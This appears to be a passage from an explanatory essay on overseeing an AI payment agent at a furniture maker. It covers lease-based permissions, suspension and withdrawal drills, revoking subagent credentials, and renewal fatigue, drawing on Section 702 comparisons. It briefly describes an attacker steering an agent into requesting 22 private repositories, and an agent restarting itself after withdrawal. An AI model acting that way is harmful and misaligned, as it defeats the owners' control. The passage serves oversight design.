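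For rarely used permissions, the finance director should therefore ask what would happen if the agent lacked the permission when it was needed, and how quickly someone could restore it. She can make cancellation inactive but keep it within the ceiling, on a 20-minute lease that starts when the bank sends a fraud alert, which the agent cannot produce itself. The renewed mandate still has 11 active permissions, and the agent can stop a suspicious transfer at night without waiting for her. She should test the lease with a false alarm twice a year, since real use will be too rare to show whether it works.

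### Withdrawing the mandate

Stopping the agent should be easier than starting it again. The accounts manager, her deputy and the accountant should each be able to suspend payments without asking anyone, because a mistaken suspension normally just makes a few bills late. Only the finance director should be able to restore the mandate or end it for good. The agent has no say in that decision, unlike the president, who can veto a repeal of the 2001 force authorisation. Similarly, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that FBI staff involved in an improper search immediately lose their access to the raw data.

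Unfinished work needs different treatment at an ordinary expiry than in an emergency. An ordinary expiry can be handled as in Section 702, with written terms for what continues and until when. After an earlier version of the law expired in 2008, the surveillance court relied on the transition clause to hold that it could still enforce an instruction to a company. The furniture maker's mandate could allow transfers already with the bank on 30 June to go ahead, hold those scheduled for July until a person approves them, and require the agent to hand over every open invoice with a note of what is missing. A run-off of nine months would be longer than the mandate itself, and a day or two is enough.

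If someone suspects that a thief controls the agent, the company should stop everything the agent has under way. It cancels the scheduled transfers, withdraws the credentials and asks the bank to stop any payments it still can. It does not rely on the agent for the list of pending payments.

Withdrawing an agent's mandate must also end its subagents' authority in the same step. If every subagent's credential depends on the agent's own, cancelling the agent's credential cancels them all, but a subagent with a separate copy of a password would still have access. Even in a well-designed system, withdrawal takes time, because services may store an old credential for a while and complete requests they have already accepted. If the bank takes ten minutes to recognise the change and the agent can send a €2,200 payment every minute, another €22,000 can leave the account. The company should calculate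 this amount in advance.

An organization can test whether withdrawal works by running a drill. On a test account, someone withdraws the mandate while the agent is sending a batch of one-cent payments and a subagent is halfway through comparing invoices. A colleague then tries every old credential and records when the last one stops working. The drill should also check that the agent cannot restart itself from a timer or a saved note, and that someone in the office still knows how to pay a bill by hand.

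Parkinson and colleagues suggest a complementary method called model checking, in which a program explores every sequence of requests, releases and expiries up to a set length, looking for one that breaks a rule. This can reveal a rare sequence that no drill would include. But it checks only the system as its designers described it, so a drill is more likely to find something they left out, such as a forgotten password.

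### Whether frequent renewal brings back careless approval

People who see many approval prompts stop reading them, and expiry dates add more prompts. If all 18 permissions lapsed every week, the finance director would face more than 450 decisions in six months, and she would soon be renewing them all with one click. The expired authorisations in Congress suggest that expiry dates pass without review when there are more of them than anyone has time to consider.

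The remedy is to keep leases short but renew them automatically under terms the finance director has already set, so she sees none of them until the agent reaches a limit. The software can then combine the agent's requests. In the simulation by Parkinson and colleagues, an attacker makes an agent that should be summarising comments ask for 22 private code repositories that its remaining allowance does not cover. The owner sees one strange request for all 22 instead of 22 ordinary-looking requests. The software writes the explanation from its own records, because the attacker may control what the agent reports.

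The finance director still has to review a one-page ledger twice a year and decide whether to renew the mandate, and may do so carelessly, particularly after several uneventful terms. A good record also creates pressure to relax the checks that helped produce it. After the FBI's compliance improved, it considered letting supervisors who are not lawyers approve some searches for information about Americans. DOJ OIG reports that the FBI decided against this for the time being but kept the option open.

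The accountant can test whether she reads the renewal form carefully by adding one permission she ought to refuse, such as changing suppliers' bank details. The software should block this permission even if she approves it. If she does approve it, he should send the whole form back, and the agent should prepare payments for individual approval until she has read the form properly.
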